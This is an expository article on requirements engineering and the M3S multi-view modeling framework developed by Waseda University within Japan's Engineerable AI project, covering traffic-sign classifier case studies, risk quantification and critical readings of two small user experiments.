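# Requirements, modeling and design patterns for machine-learning systems in Japan's Engineerable AI project

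## The project and the difficulty of specifying a learned component

Engineerable AI (eAI) was a Japanese research project on how to build machine-learning systems that engineers can specify, check and correct. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, supported it from 1 January 2021 to 31 March 2025. Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo led it. One of its groups, under Hironori Washizaki at Waseda University, worked on requirements engineering, which means finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do and under what limits. The group's main products are a modeling framework called M3S and a catalog of design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems.

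### Organization and origins

Eight groups belonged to eAI at its end, according to JST's final report on the project, *終了報告書 （本格研究）*. NII and the Universities of Tokyo and Kyushu studied ways to repair deep neural networks. The Institute of Science Tokyo and Hokkaido University worked on models that learn from little data or handle structure, and the National Cancer Center and Keio University collected medical images. Waseda worked on modeling and analysis techniques for highly reliable machine-learning systems and on a framework for such systems. Its two tasks had not changed since JST's annual report for 2021, although other researchers had changed universities.

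JST's *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems* names the three feasibility studies that JST merged to form the project. Toshimitsu Ushio had worked on data-driven control with formal methods, and Kenji Suzuki on deep-learning models that handle both images and symbolic data. The Waseda work grew out of the third study, Nobukazu Yoshioka's, on creating value with reliable machine-learning systems. JST adopted that study, called QAML, in fiscal 2018.

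In the 2019 poster *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues describe QAML's aim as combining the deductive reasoning of software engineering, which goes from rules to behavior, with the inductive reasoning of machine learning, which goes from examples to behavior. The study had 18 members from industry and 16 from academia, and both Ishikawa and Washizaki appear on its organization chart. One of its ideas about requirements was to make them more ambitious as evidence accumulated. A team would begin with a low-risk service that is easy to learn, such as a vehicle inside a factory, then move to private grounds, and only then to public roads.

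eAI's best-known results, fewer missed atypical lesions in two cancers and fewer dangerous recognition errors in driving, tested other techniques of the project. JST's evaluators gave eAI an A and credited it with assembling a framework of methods and tools. In JST's *未来社会創造事業 探索加速型本格研究 事後評価結果* they also listed what remained, including trying the techniques out in the field and making practical tools available.

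### Why ordinary specification fails

In conventional development, a team agrees on a specification with the customer, writes rules that satisfy it, and finishes when the system meets it. A learned component, whose behavior comes from training on data, is hard to specify in advance. Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2019) explain why in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証*, an article on testing such systems. Developers choose the training data and write the learning program, but that program sets the model's parameters, and people can hardly interpret the parameters of a deep network. Developers therefore cannot estimate how well the model will perform until they train it and try it, so they cannot promise a performance figure in a contract.

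In *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) discuss the researcher Kästner's remark that a trained model is itself a kind of specification, since it is a description of how to behave that is learned from data. The behavior can therefore be wrong even when the learning algorithm contains no error.

The measured figure also holds only for the test data. In *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023) describe a Google model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that scored very well in the laboratory and was then used in Thai hospitals. There, about 20% of the images fell short of the quality that training and evaluation had assumed, and accuracy dropped. That assumption was in effect a requirement on the hospitals. An assumption that is correct at release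 can also become false later. Ishikawa and Tokumoto point out that customers' habits, the objects on a road and the properties of cameras all change after release, so somebody has to keep monitoring the component in operation.

### A speed sign, with invented numbers

Take a classifier that reads traffic signs for a car. The following table uses invented numbers for a test on 10,000 images.

| Sign in the image | Images | Read as 30 km/h | Read as 80 km/h | Read as another sign |
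|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 500 | 440 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 km/h | 500 | 5 | 490 | 5 |
| Any other sign | 9,000 | 10 | 10 | 8,980 (8,870 correctly) |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, which here is (440 + 490 + 8,870) / 10,000, or 98%. Recall is the share of images in one class that the model classifies correctly. For 30 km/h signs it is 440 / 500, or 88%. Precision is the share of images given a particular label that actually belong to that class. The model labels 455 images as 30 km/h signs, and 440 of those labels are correct, so precision for that class is 96.7%.

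The misclassification rate from one class to another is the share of images of the first class that the model assigns to the second. The rate can differ by direction. It is 40 / 500, or 8%, from 30 to 80 km/h and 5 / 500, or 1%, from 80 to 30 km/h. If N(i) is the number of images of class i, and n(i, j) is the number of those that the model classifies as class j, then the recall of class i is n(i, i) / N(i) and the misclassification rate from i to j is n(i, j) / N(i).

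So a model with 98% accuracy reads about one 30 km/h sign in twelve as 80 km/h. Recall does not reveal the problem either, because it would still be 88% if the model had read all 60 of the missed signs as 20 km/h, a much less dangerous error. A useful requirement has to specify the error, for example by stating that the model may read at most 1% of 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h. With 500 test images, that limit is five images, so whether the model passes depends a good deal on which images are in the test set.

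eAI's researchers made this argument from the beginning. NII's *要求に応じてAIを仕立て上げる* (2021), a poster for the project, contrasts a proud 95% accuracy with poor results in the particular situations that matter. In a talk two years later, Ishikawa (2023), in *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, argued that an average such as 85% correct can hardly make a system safe or trustworthy. Retraining makes matters worse, because it can move the errors around. The QAML poster illustrates this with a model whose overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82% after its developers add data, while its weak areas shift and multiply.

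The 1% figure does not come from the training data. Maalej and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate the metric, the acceptable value and the classes that matter most. Where a precise number would be premature, they suggest agreeing on broad levels, for example 80 to 89.9% precision for a first release. Ishikawa and Tokumoto consider the surrounding system. If a car fails to recognize another vehicle far ahead, no collision follows, so testers should look for the recognition failures that can lead to danger. In both approaches, the limit on the learned component depends on facts about business, traffic and control that a data scientist may not know.

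### What practitioners and reviews report

Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019), in *How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems*, analyzed a questionnaire that 278 people with practical experience of machine-learning systems answered in June and July 2018. About a third of them worked in manufacturing and nearly half in software or information services. The organizers recruited them through a machine-learning engineering community, academic and professional mailing lists, and social media, so the sample probably leans toward people who already worried about quality.

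On testing and quality assurance, 40% of respondents chose the most drastic answer, that existing ways of thinking would hardly work and the field needed fundamentally different ones. Maalej and colleagues summarize the survey as identifying the problem as customers who understood too little or expected too much. Safety had been an important quality in past projects for 16% of respondents, while 26% expected it to be important in future ones. For long-term maintenance and changing conditions, the share rose from 27% to 44%.

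The survey is now dated, but an international one found much the same four years later. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports 188 complete responses from 25 countries, collected between January and April 2022. Practitioners rated understanding the problem and its requirements as the most complex stage of a project. Two thirds named managing customers' expectations among the hardest activities, and 57% named aligning requirements with data. Project leads and data scientists did most of the requirements work; only 11% of respondents reported a requirements engineer doing it. Teams most often recorded requirements in interactive notebooks, the documents in which data scientists run their code, and about 17% of respondents said that nobody documented requirements. The percentages are less precise than the published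 confidence intervals suggest. Those intervals are a fraction of a point wide, whereas an ordinary interval for a share near one half, with about 170 answers, spans about seven points either way.

*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) identifies 126 primary studies published up to July 2023, most of them on eliciting and analyzing requirements. The most common challenges were specification, explainability, and the gap between machine-learning engineers and end users. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* (Martins, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine existing reviews and identifies remaining problems in non-functional requirements (qualities such as fairness or speed), collaboration between stakeholders, and research within industry.

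The newest papers differ in tone. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) describes an active subfield, while *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) says that requirements engineering is the least studied phase of development and that its methods for machine learning are weakly evaluated. Both could be right, since a field can produce many proposals and test few of them. However, the claim of weak evaluation rests on a mapping study by Villamizar and colleagues that covers literature only up to December 2020.

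*Reshaping the SDLC* also describes a newer practice for systems built on large language models. Teams write requirements directly as reference data, scoring rules and thresholds, and run them as tests throughout the system's life. The 1% limit for speed signs would fit that form easily, but the reason for choosing 1% would not. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) looks for such information in model cards and datasheets, the documents in which developers describe a model's intended use, its limits and its data.

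*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) is a case study of a public-sector text-classification system over 15 months. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the organization had ever formalized only 40%. Most had emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration after modeling began. The study covers one system in one organization, but it suggests that a method that depends on having complete requirements before training will miss most of them.

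### Six notations and two earlier methods

Engineers have long described large systems through several views, each covering one aspect in a suitable notation. The Waseda group worked with six existing notations.

- The AI Project Canvas is a one-page form for the business side of a project: the value it promises, its users and other stakeholders, its integration with other systems, and its finances.
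- The ML Canvas, by Dorard, is a similar form for the learning task. It covers what the model should predict, from which data, and how the team will evaluate and monitor it.
- A SysML architecture diagram shows the components of a system and how they communicate, here the camera, the sign classifier and the speed controller. SysML is a general modeling language for systems engineering.
- A KAOS goal model is a tree that breaks a high-level goal into smaller goals until each is measurable. "Obey speed limits" might sit near the top and the 1% limit at a leaf.
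- STAMP/STPA is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions between interacting parts, such as an order to accelerate to 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

Others had already combined views for machine learning. GR4ML, which its developers describe on a University of Toronto page, has three. The business view starts from strategic goals and works down to decisions, the questions behind them, and the insights that would answer those questions. For example, a grocer who wants less waste must decide how much to order, and so needs to know how much customers will buy next week. In the analytics design view, that insight becomes a prediction goal, with candidate algorithms and the quality requirements that influence the choice among them. The data preparation view covers the tables and cleaning steps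 the prediction needs. Explicit links connect the three views, so a reader can trace a data table to the business goal it serves.

Villamizar and colleagues object that GR4ML leaves out infrastructure and user experience, and that the ML Canvas may be too simple for real projects. In their broader method, perspective-based specification (PerSpecML), a team works through 59 concerns under five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. A diagram shows how the concerns relate and who should discuss each. They started with a catalog of 45 concerns, which they put to a focus group of eight practitioners. They later tried the method in two university courses, with practitioners in a research and development initiative, and in two case studies at a large Brazilian e-commerce company. Participants found later versions easier to use and more useful.

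Washizaki's group finds the same gaps in both methods. Neither has a separate view for safety or a place for the argument that the finished system is acceptable. A team using either method also analyzes the system in one place and trains the model in another, with nothing to keep the two consistent. When a test shows that the model misclassifies 8% of 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h, the team has no traceability, meaning no link from the test result up to the goals it affects and back down. The group assessed the earlier, 45-concern version of Villamizar's method, but the later version keeps the same five perspectives, so the point about safety seems to stand. M3S is the group's attempt to fill these gaps, with six linked views and a connection to the software that trains the model.

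## Case studies: modeling a traffic-sign recognizer from six views

The most complete demonstration of M3S (Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems) is a case study that the Waseda group published in 2024. It covers a traffic-sign classifier for a car with level-3 autonomy, which drives itself under certain conditions and hands control back to the driver outside them. The classifier takes color images from a camera on the car and passes its result to a second learned model, which selects the car's action. The group trained and tested the classifier on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of images in 43 classes.

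The car is meant to drive on highways and suburban roads. Highways have no pedestrians or bicycles, and so no signs about them, while suburban roads have plenty of both. Highways are the better choice economically, but users would prefer suburban roads. The team decided in advance to prioritize highways if no version of the classifier worked for both.

The case study involved a car that no carmaker was building. The group took the required capabilities and possible failures from a safety framework by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, and the overall design from a safety-case framework by Aurora, an American self-driving company. Industry practitioners reviewed the case and its results during the work.

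### How a safety guide led to the views

The group chose its views by working through ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety provisions into standards. *Metamodel-Based Multi-View Modeling Framework for Machine Learning Systems* (Husen, Washizaki and colleagues, 2023) lists the steps the group adopted from the guide. A team identifies the users and anyone else affected, including vulnerable people, then the intended use, then possible misuse. It then looks for hazards at each stage of use, evaluates the risk from each, and reduces every intolerable risk.

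They then assigned notations to the steps. The customer and stakeholder boxes of the AI Project Canvas identify the people affected, and the KAOS goal model describes the intended use. STAMP/STPA is used to identify misuse and, with the architecture diagram, hazards that arise when components communicate badly. STAMP/STPA and the safety case are used together to evaluate and reduce risks.

The 2023 version had five views, and its Safety view contained both the hazard analysis and the safety case. The 2024 version moves the safety case into its own view, called Argumentation. It also puts Architecture before Goal, so that the team knows the components before it assigns performance goals to them.

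This origin explains why M3S covers the safety questions that GR4ML and PerSpecML leave out. It is a weaker reason for choosing these six views, because a team could follow the same steps with other notations. The safety guide also gives no special place to fairness or privacy, so a team using M3S would have to add them as goals.

### From business value to safety argument

The team began with the **Value** view and filled in the AI Project Canvas from the case description. The canvas's boxes for the value proposition, outputs, costs and integration each provide input to a later view or take input back from one.

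For the **ML Task** view, the team copied the value proposition unchanged into the ML Canvas and derived the other boxes from it. One box, the impact simulation, estimates before release the effects of correct and incorrect predictions. The team filled it in by adding detail to the outputs in the business canvas. By then the team knew enough about the data and the task to train some first versions of the classifier with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), while the modeling continued.

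For the **Architecture** view, the team turned each item in the integration box into a system requirement, divided the requirements among components in a SysML diagram, and specified how the components communicate.

In the **Goal** view, the value proposition and the impact simulation became high-level goals in a KAOS tree. The team broke these down until a single metric could measure each leaf. It then compared three trained versions against these leaf goals. Version A was clearly the best, but none met every requirement.

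The team therefore knew the classifier's weaknesses before it started on the **Safety** view. It redrew the architecture diagram as a control structure, which shows how components control one another, and searched it for unsafe control actions. The team then proposed a countermeasure for each possible cause of such an action, taking into account the limits of the existing versions.

The **Argumentation** view combined these results in a safety case. The safety case links the top goal of the KAOS tree to the safety constraints and countermeasures, and then to specific solutions in the data, training and architecture. One solution was DNN repair, which adjusts a trained deep neural network to reduce chosen errors while limiting harm to its other outputs. The safety case includes the repair settings in a form the training pipeline can run.

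The group describes two other orders in which a team can work. In the model-first approach, developers start with an existing classifier and work backward to find out which goals it can serve. In the parallel approach, modeling and experiments start together. The group considers the parallel approach the best use of M3S and the hardest to do properly.

### Four types of link

What connects the views is a metamodel, a model of the notations themselves that states which elements each has and how they may be linked. The group built it by comparing elements from different notations in pairs and assigning each connection to one of four types:

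- **Same:** two views contain one and the same element, and the descriptions must match. The value proposition in the two canvases is an example.
- **Similar:** one element is a more specific version of the other. An item in the integration box becomes a component in the architecture diagram.
- **Aggregation:** one element is part of another, as a label is part of a dataset.
- **Contribution:** the two elements depend on each other. The measured performance of a model contributes to achieving a performance goal.

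Husen and colleagues describe a pilot study in which different people had written an ML Canvas and a safety case for the same highway car, without such links between them. The canvas described the driving conditions only in general terms, while the safety case singled out rain as a risk. Both documents affect what counts as a good dataset, so it was unclear whether the training images had to include rain. The version built with M3S links the impact simulation in the canvas to the solution in the safety case, and the team can correct the canvas to match the safety case.

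Most links in the metamodel are contributions, which show that a change in one element may affect another, but not how. The 2023 prototype could block connections that the metamodel does not allow. That check would not detect the rain problem, because the two boxes may well be connected and still have contradictory contents, so someone has to read them. The link types are also a little uncertain, as the group describes the link between an ordinary goal and a safety goal as aggregation in one place and as similarity in another.

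### What the tool does

The group built its prototype as plugins for Astah System Safety, a commercial modeling program that already supported SysML, safety cases and STAMP/STPA. The plugins add the two canvases and connect the program to Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that tracks training experiments.

An engineer sets a minimum performance for a leaf of the goal tree, either in a window or by writing the goal in a format the software can parse. The prototype supports accuracy, precision, recall and misclassification rate. When the engineer selects a version of the classifier, the plugin fetches its test results from the pipeline and colors each goal to show whether it was met. It then follows the links to mark the affected elements in the other views. For example, if the classifier misreads speed signs more often than the limit allows, the plugin can mark a component or the value proposition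 as affected.

In the other direction, the engineer starts a repair from the modeling program by writing the repair settings into a solution element of the safety case, choosing the version to repair and naming the new one. Another plugin starts ordinary training runs with chosen hyperparameters. DVC stores the resulting model with its metadata and test results.

Other model-driven tools, such as ML-Quadrat, generate the training code from the model. M3S only exchanges settings and results with existing training code, which suits teams whose data scientists already have a pipeline. The group has connected M3S to only one modeling program and one experiment tracker, but argues that others would work, such as Enterprise Architect and the Eclipse Modeling Framework.

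These records are meant to make a release decision accountable. If someone asks a year later why the company put a particular version in the car, the stored test results show which limits that version failed, the links connect those limits to the business and safety goals at stake, and the safety case shows which repair the team tried and with what settings. However, the links cannot show that a limit was right. If the 1% limit for misread speed signs is too lenient, the tool will still mark the goal as met.

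### The repaired versions still fell short

The team repaired version A in two ways. One repair gave equal priority to the two classes it was meant to improve, and the other favored the one with worse performance. Both repairs improved the classifier, but neither met all the requirements.

The team then looked at the images that the classifier had got wrong. Some were so poor that the team considered them too extreme for a level-3 car, which can hand control back to the driver. The team could either remove these images from the test data or fit better cameras so that the classifier would rarely receive them. It added both options to the safety case as solutions and their costs to the AI Project Canvas. It went ahead with the balanced repair for further integration and noted the better camera as a future improvement.

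Removing difficult test images after a model has failed on them is suspect because it can turn a failure into a pass without changing the model. The team's reason for doing so is sound only if the car can recognize bad viewing conditions and hand over control in time. As with the Thai hospitals' eye images, the assumption about image quality is a requirement, here on the camera and the handover function. If the team records such a change, M3S makes it easier to find and question later. M3S does not prevent a team from continuing with a version that misses its requirements, and this team did so.

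The group concludes that its metamodel "ensures" consistency, but the case study can't establish that. The people who filled in the models had also designed the links, so they knew what belonged where. They also chose the car, the requirements and the repair method. The case study can show that the approach is feasible. The six notations fit together, the tool exchanges data with a real training pipeline, and a failed test can lead to a new entry in a business plan. The group has published its diagrams and trained models, so others can check the example in detail.

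The case study does not show whether another team would build similar models, or would reach a better decision with them than without. A competent data scientist with no framework would probably also have looked at the misclassified images and noticed their quality. M3S may have helped more with the next step, entering costs in the business canvas, but there was no second team for comparison. The group chose a case study partly because outside participants would need too much time to go through the whole process, which suggests that M3S would also be time-consuming in practice.

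The team also carried out only the first eight of the process's 11 steps, ending with the performance tests. The remaining three are an integration test to check the Architecture view, monitoring for changes in the data to check the ML Task view, and monitoring whether the system delivers the value promised in the Value view. Traceability should be most useful in the two monitoring steps, when a classifier that was good enough at release starts to fail and someone needs to know which goals are at risk.

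### Putting a number on the risk

STAMP/STPA identifies an unsafe action but has no detailed way to analyze problems specific to machine learning, such as uncertain predictions. Okubo, Husen and colleagues (2024) propose Classification Uncertainty Risk Analysis (CURA) to fill that gap in *機械学習システムのための不確実性を考慮した安全性解析およびリスク定量化手法*. CURA draws on STPA and an existing method for analyzing the risks of uncertain predictions in automated driving, and is meant to quantify the risk as well as describe it. The researchers tried it on traffic-sign classification and the resulting behavior of the car.

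A calculation much simpler than a full risk analysis shows why a misclassification rate is not yet a risk. Let f(i) be the number of signs of class i among 1,000 signs on a route, m(i, j) the misclassification rate from class i to class j, and s(i, j) a score for the severity of that error. A basic measure of the risk is then

f(i) × m(i, j) × s(i, j).

In the invented test from the previous section, the classifier read 8% of 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 signs on a suburban route are 30 km/h signs, but only 10 of every 1,000 on a highway. The same classifier would make this error 32 times per 1,000 signs in the suburbs and 0.8 times on the highway. Multiplying each rate by a severity score of 10 gives a risk of 320 in the suburbs and 8 on the highway.

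The confusion matrix, a table of true classes against assigned classes, supplies only m. The frequencies come from the route. The severity depends on how the rest of the car responds to a wrong reading. A hazard analysis can help establish that, but people still have to assign the severity scores, and the result depends heavily on those scores.

The work continued after the JST project ended. Okubo, Washizaki and colleagues published a refereed paper, *Data-Driven and Scenario-Based Risk Analysis Considering Uncertainty in Machine Learning Systems*, in November 2025.

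### Other tasks and an industrial partner

M3S has a procedure for adding and removing views. A team lists what its project needs to analyze, checks which notation covers each item, and proposes changes where something is missing or unnecessary. The team then accepts or rejects each proposal based on its likely impact and updates the metamodel.

Members of the group have used this flexibility in two ways. Hironori Takeuchi of Musashi University and others worked on aligning machine-learning projects with the business through enterprise architecture, which models a whole organization's processes and systems. In 2023 they applied the framework to recognizing names and similar items in text. That year Tanaka and others added a model of user activities for applications with a graphical interface, and applied it to reading text from images.

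These extensions concern the analysis and leave the link to training largely unchanged. A text-recognition system needs error rates per character or per word, and a system that predicts quantities needs a measure of the size of its errors. A KAOS leaf can include either measure, but the plugins would need new code to retrieve it. The repair method is also mainly for image classification. M3S is therefore more general as a way of thinking about a system than as a working tool, and the group regards its generality as unproven.

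The automotive work has moved closer to industry. *A Framework for Developing Reliable Machine Learning Systems and its Application* (Washizaki, Husen and colleagues, 2024) describes an application of M3S to mobility. *A Framework for Developing Reliable Machine Learning Systems Including Risk Analysis* (Okubo, Husen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automobile case that includes the risk analysis. One co-author works at Aisin, a large Japanese maker of car parts. His participation makes the case more likely to resemble a real engineering problem, but it is still not a trial by an independent user.

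### Comparison with a survey of experts

The six views follow from what a safety analysis has to cover. Another way to choose views is to ask the people who will read them. Moin, Badii and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Architecture Frameworks by Including Modern Stakeholders and their Views/Viewpoints*, using interviews and an online survey of 61 experts conducted between July and September 2021. They distinguish a view, which describes one system, from a viewpoint, which is the reusable template for such a description. They found that established frameworks for describing software and organizations had no viewpoint for data scientists or data engineers. They propose two new categories, analytics modeling for building the models and analytics operations for deploying them and processing data at scale.

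The ML Task view in M3S covers some of the work of both data scientists and data engineers, with one canvas for data collection, desired performance and later monitoring. The survey suggests that a single canvas may be too coarse, because respondents preferred different notations for the two groups. For work among data scientists, they ranked mathematical notation first, followed by charts. For data engineers, they ranked data flow diagrams first. M3S permits formal specifications in the goal tree but otherwise includes little mathematics.

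The canvases in M3S should suit business stakeholders reasonably well, since survey respondents ranked text documents second for that group, after charts. Respondents ranked text documents first for safety and compliance engineers, privacy officers and ethics boards, but M3S gives safety engineers a control diagram and a graph of arguments. The survey asked which notation each group would prefer, though, and the preferred one may be poor for finding unsafe control actions.

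The sample also limits the comparison. Moin and colleagues recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn, and 25 of the 61 respondents did not state their job. Of those who did, 12 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers and one was a data engineer. None of them said they were safety engineers, so the preference for text documents attributed to safety engineers may well be what people in other jobs think they want.

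## Controlled experiments: what the models changed for small teams

The Waseda group has published two experiments comparing people who used M3S with people who did the same job without it. The first, from 2023, had six participants and tested the models without any software. M3S did worse than plain text on the main measure. The second, from 2024, had 13 participants and tested the models together with the tool that links them to training. This time M3S did better on most measures.

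### Finding contradictions without a tool

Husen and colleagues tested whether links between views help people notice contradictions, such as the one about rain in their pilot study. They recruited six practitioners who had developed machine-learning systems and randomly divided them into two groups of three. One group read a set of M3S models, while the control group read plain-language specifications of the same requirements.

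A narrator explained the material to each group. The members wrote down every inconsistency they noticed, with a reason for it, and then agreed on a joint list. The researchers withheld the M3S software so that both groups would find it equally easy to navigate their material.

The M3S group, which had the models, found 9 inconsistencies, fewer than the control group's 12. The text of the paper reports that the control group found 50% more, but 12 is only a third more than 9. The paper also reports that the M3S group based 75% of its findings on comparing models and the rest on experience and intuition, but 75% of 9 is not a whole number. Both percentages would be right if the M3S group had found 8, so the 9 may be a misprint.

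The control group attributed all of its findings to experience and intuition. Husen and colleagues conclude that M3S makes the search more systematic, and that the M3S group found less because it had trouble navigating the models and needed a tool. The first conclusion partly reflects the materials, since people given linked diagrams will tend to compare them. Still, the control group could have compared requirements with each other, and apparently never did. A conflict between two named elements is also easier for someone else to check than a hunch, which matters if the aim is accountability.

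The counts don't show which group did better, because the paper does not report how many inconsistencies the documents contained or how many of the findings were correct. The control group's extra items could be real problems or false alarms. Planting known errors in the documents would have settled this. Husen and colleagues acknowledge that participants varied in their familiarity with models and specifications. They also acknowledge the small number of participants, which they attribute to accepting only people with machine-learning experience.

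### Two tasks for four groups

The 2024 experiment had eight participants whom the group calls practitioners, four from industry and four from academia, and five graduate students. Four practitioners and three students used M3S, and the other four practitioners and two students formed the control groups. The researchers assigned people at random but balanced their years of experience, so the two participants with 30 years each went to different groups. They did not tell the participants the aim of the research.

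The groups were balanced by years of experience but not by job. Three of the four control practitioners were project managers and the fourth worked in quality assurance. The M3S practitioners included the experiment's only data scientist and a server reliability engineer, who would probably be more comfortable with a training pipeline. Among the students, the imbalance favored the control pair, which included a software engineer.

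In the first task, each group had to choose the version of a traffic-sign classifier that best met a set of requirements, and to list any requirements it failed. The M3S groups read the requirements as linked models, set the limits in the goal tree and had the tool fetch the test results. The control groups read the requirements as text and ran the pipeline by typing commands.

The second task began with an explanation of DNN repair. Each group then repaired the version it had chosen, trying to meet as many requirements as possible. The M3S groups entered the repair settings in the safety case, and the control groups edited a configuration file. Afterwards the groups tested the repaired version and decided whether to use it or keep the original. The session ended with a questionnaire and a joint discussion.

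### Less time on the tool, more time talking

In the first task, both M3S groups spent about 3 minutes operating the tool. The control practitioners spent more than 10 minutes and the control students more than 13. But the M3S groups spent almost twice as long discussing as the control groups at the same level of experience.

The group nevertheless concludes that M3S is more efficient. It argues that the M3S practitioners used the time to debate whether the models' logic was correct, which no other team did, and that clear links between elements probably prompted the debate. That is plausible, and questioning the requirements is a good use of time. But it doesn't explain why the M3S students also talked for longer, since they had no such debate. The students went through the task three times, which may account for some of the difference.

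So whether M3S is more efficient depends on how one counts discussion. Suppose a control group of practitioners talks for d minutes and the matching M3S group for 2d. The control group then needs about 10 + d minutes and the M3S group about 3 + 2d, so M3S is faster overall only if d is below about 7. For the students, the break-even value of d is about 10 minutes. If the discussion is a benefit, as the group believes, M3S gave these teams a better conversation in a similar amount of time, rather than saving them time.

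M3S had a clearer advantage in the repair task, where the control groups spent longer both operating the tool and talking. The difference was large for students but slight for practitioners. The M3S practitioners' second repair of the classifier took less than half as long as the control practitioners' only attempt, although the researchers note that practice would explain part of that.

None of these times include building the models. The participants received finished M3S models, and a real team would have to create them first.

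### The limit that the control groups missed

Both M3S groups produced a classifier that met all six targets. Both control groups missed one of them, the limit on how often the classifier reads a 60 km/h sign as 80 km/h.

| Measure | Target | Practitioners, M3S | Practitioners, control | Students, M3S | Students, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | at least 90% | 95% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
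| Overall precision | at least 80% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 60 km/h read as 80 km/h | at most 2% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 100 km/h read as 120 km/h | at most 20% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Precision, "no overtaking" | at least 80% | 90% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Recall, "no overtaking" | at least 80% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The control groups did as well or better on accuracy, precision and recall. The researchers' explanation is that a misclassification rate involves a pair of classes, so deciding which classes the repair should favor takes more thought. They think M3S helps with that harder decision and is less useful when a single metric matters.

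The table gives this explanation some support. The other targets were easy to meet, so the M3S groups were right to give up a point of accuracy to get below the 2% limit. A goal tree that colors the one unmet goal could well steer a team toward that trade. However, the second misclassification rate does not fit the explanation. The article says the M3S students reduced it as well, but in its own figures they misread 100 km/h signs about twice as often as the control students. The 20% target for that error may also be a misprint for 2%, though all four groups would have met either target.

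The margins on the missed limit were small. The standard GTSRB test set has 450 images of 60 km/h signs, and the four rates in the table match 5, 10, 9 and 17 errors out of 450. If the groups used that set, the control practitioners missed the limit by one image, and the M3S students would have missed it with one more error.

The M3S groups also made more repair attempts. The practitioners repaired the classifier twice and the students three times, while the control practitioners repaired it once and the article mentions no second attempt by the control students. The repair method is partly random, so a team that repeats it can keep its best result. If one attempt had a 40% chance of meeting the limit, two independent attempts would have a 64% chance and three a 78% chance. The software makes it possible to try again quickly, and this advantage would exist even if the safety case and the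 goal tree influenced no one's decisions.

### Confidence, and what lay behind it

The questionnaire offered four answers to each statement, with no neutral option. The group reports the share of positive sentiment after giving extra weight to strong answers.

| Statement | M3S | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the team's impact analysis | 72.3% | 62.5% |
| Easy to evaluate different versions of the classifier | 100% | 85.7% |
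| Easy to see their effect on the performance requirements | 100% | 50% |
| Easy to see their effect on the overall requirements | 88.8% | 12.5% |
| Confident in the repair settings | 62.5% | 100% |

These percentages come from seven M3S users and six controls. The group does not state the weights, but most of the figures can be reproduced if strong answers counted double. In that case, five of the six controls found it hard to see the effect on the overall requirements, compared with one of the seven M3S users. This is the experiment's best evidence for traceability, because the gap between the two groups is wider for questions about the goals above the classifier than for questions about the classifier itself. One comment from the M3S practitioners was that the automatic marking of unmet elements helped them, even though they had to recheck it.

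For the first task, the group measured time and confidence but did not score whether the teams had chosen the best version or listed the right unmet requirements. The results therefore cannot show whether teams that felt able to trace an effect had traced it correctly.

The repair settings are the only item on which M3S did clearly worse. The group suspects that its tool hides too much. One participant said the repair process was not visible from the modeling side, and another, who did not know the method, wanted to see it in detail. M3S users also complained about randomness, because when they repeated the repair, they got results that did not match their settings. Someone who runs the repair only once cannot notice this. Everyone in the control groups was confident in settings that produced a classifier over the limit, so the M3S users' doubts may have been better founded.

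The two sides were almost equal on how easy it was to decide the settings, with M3S 1.5 points behind. M3S was 38.8 points ahead on judging what the repair had improved or worsened across the overall requirements.

### Models or software

The M3S groups had linked models and a graphical tool, while the control groups had text and a command line, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the tool. The researchers treat the two as one package and do not list this among their threats to validity. They name the graphical interface as the main reason users found the repair function easier to use, and one control participant asked for a graphical interface.

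The 2023 experiment comes closest to testing the models alone, and in it people who read models found fewer inconsistencies than those who read text. Together, the two results make it a serious possibility that the software accounted for all of M3S's advantage in 2024, but they don't prove it because the tasks were different. A fairer comparison would give the control groups the same text plus a simple dashboard showing which limits each version fails. If M3S still did better, the difference could be attributed to the models.

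Another difficulty is that the researchers wrote the control groups' requirements by translating the finished M3S models into text. This was a reasonable way to give everyone the same information, but text derived from diagrams may read worse than a specification written as text from the start. It also gave the control groups the results of an M3S analysis, including limits that an ordinary team might never have written down. The first effect would favor M3S and the second would count against it, and nobody knows which was larger.

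The experiment also had only four groups. People in each group talked to one another and produced one classifier together, so there are four observations of times and performance, or two comparisons. If M3S made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, M3S would do better in both a quarter of the time. The researchers respond to worries about the sample by noting that it included both practitioners and students, with varied experience. That makes the result a little more general, but it leaves only one comparison at each level of experience.

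### No larger trial since

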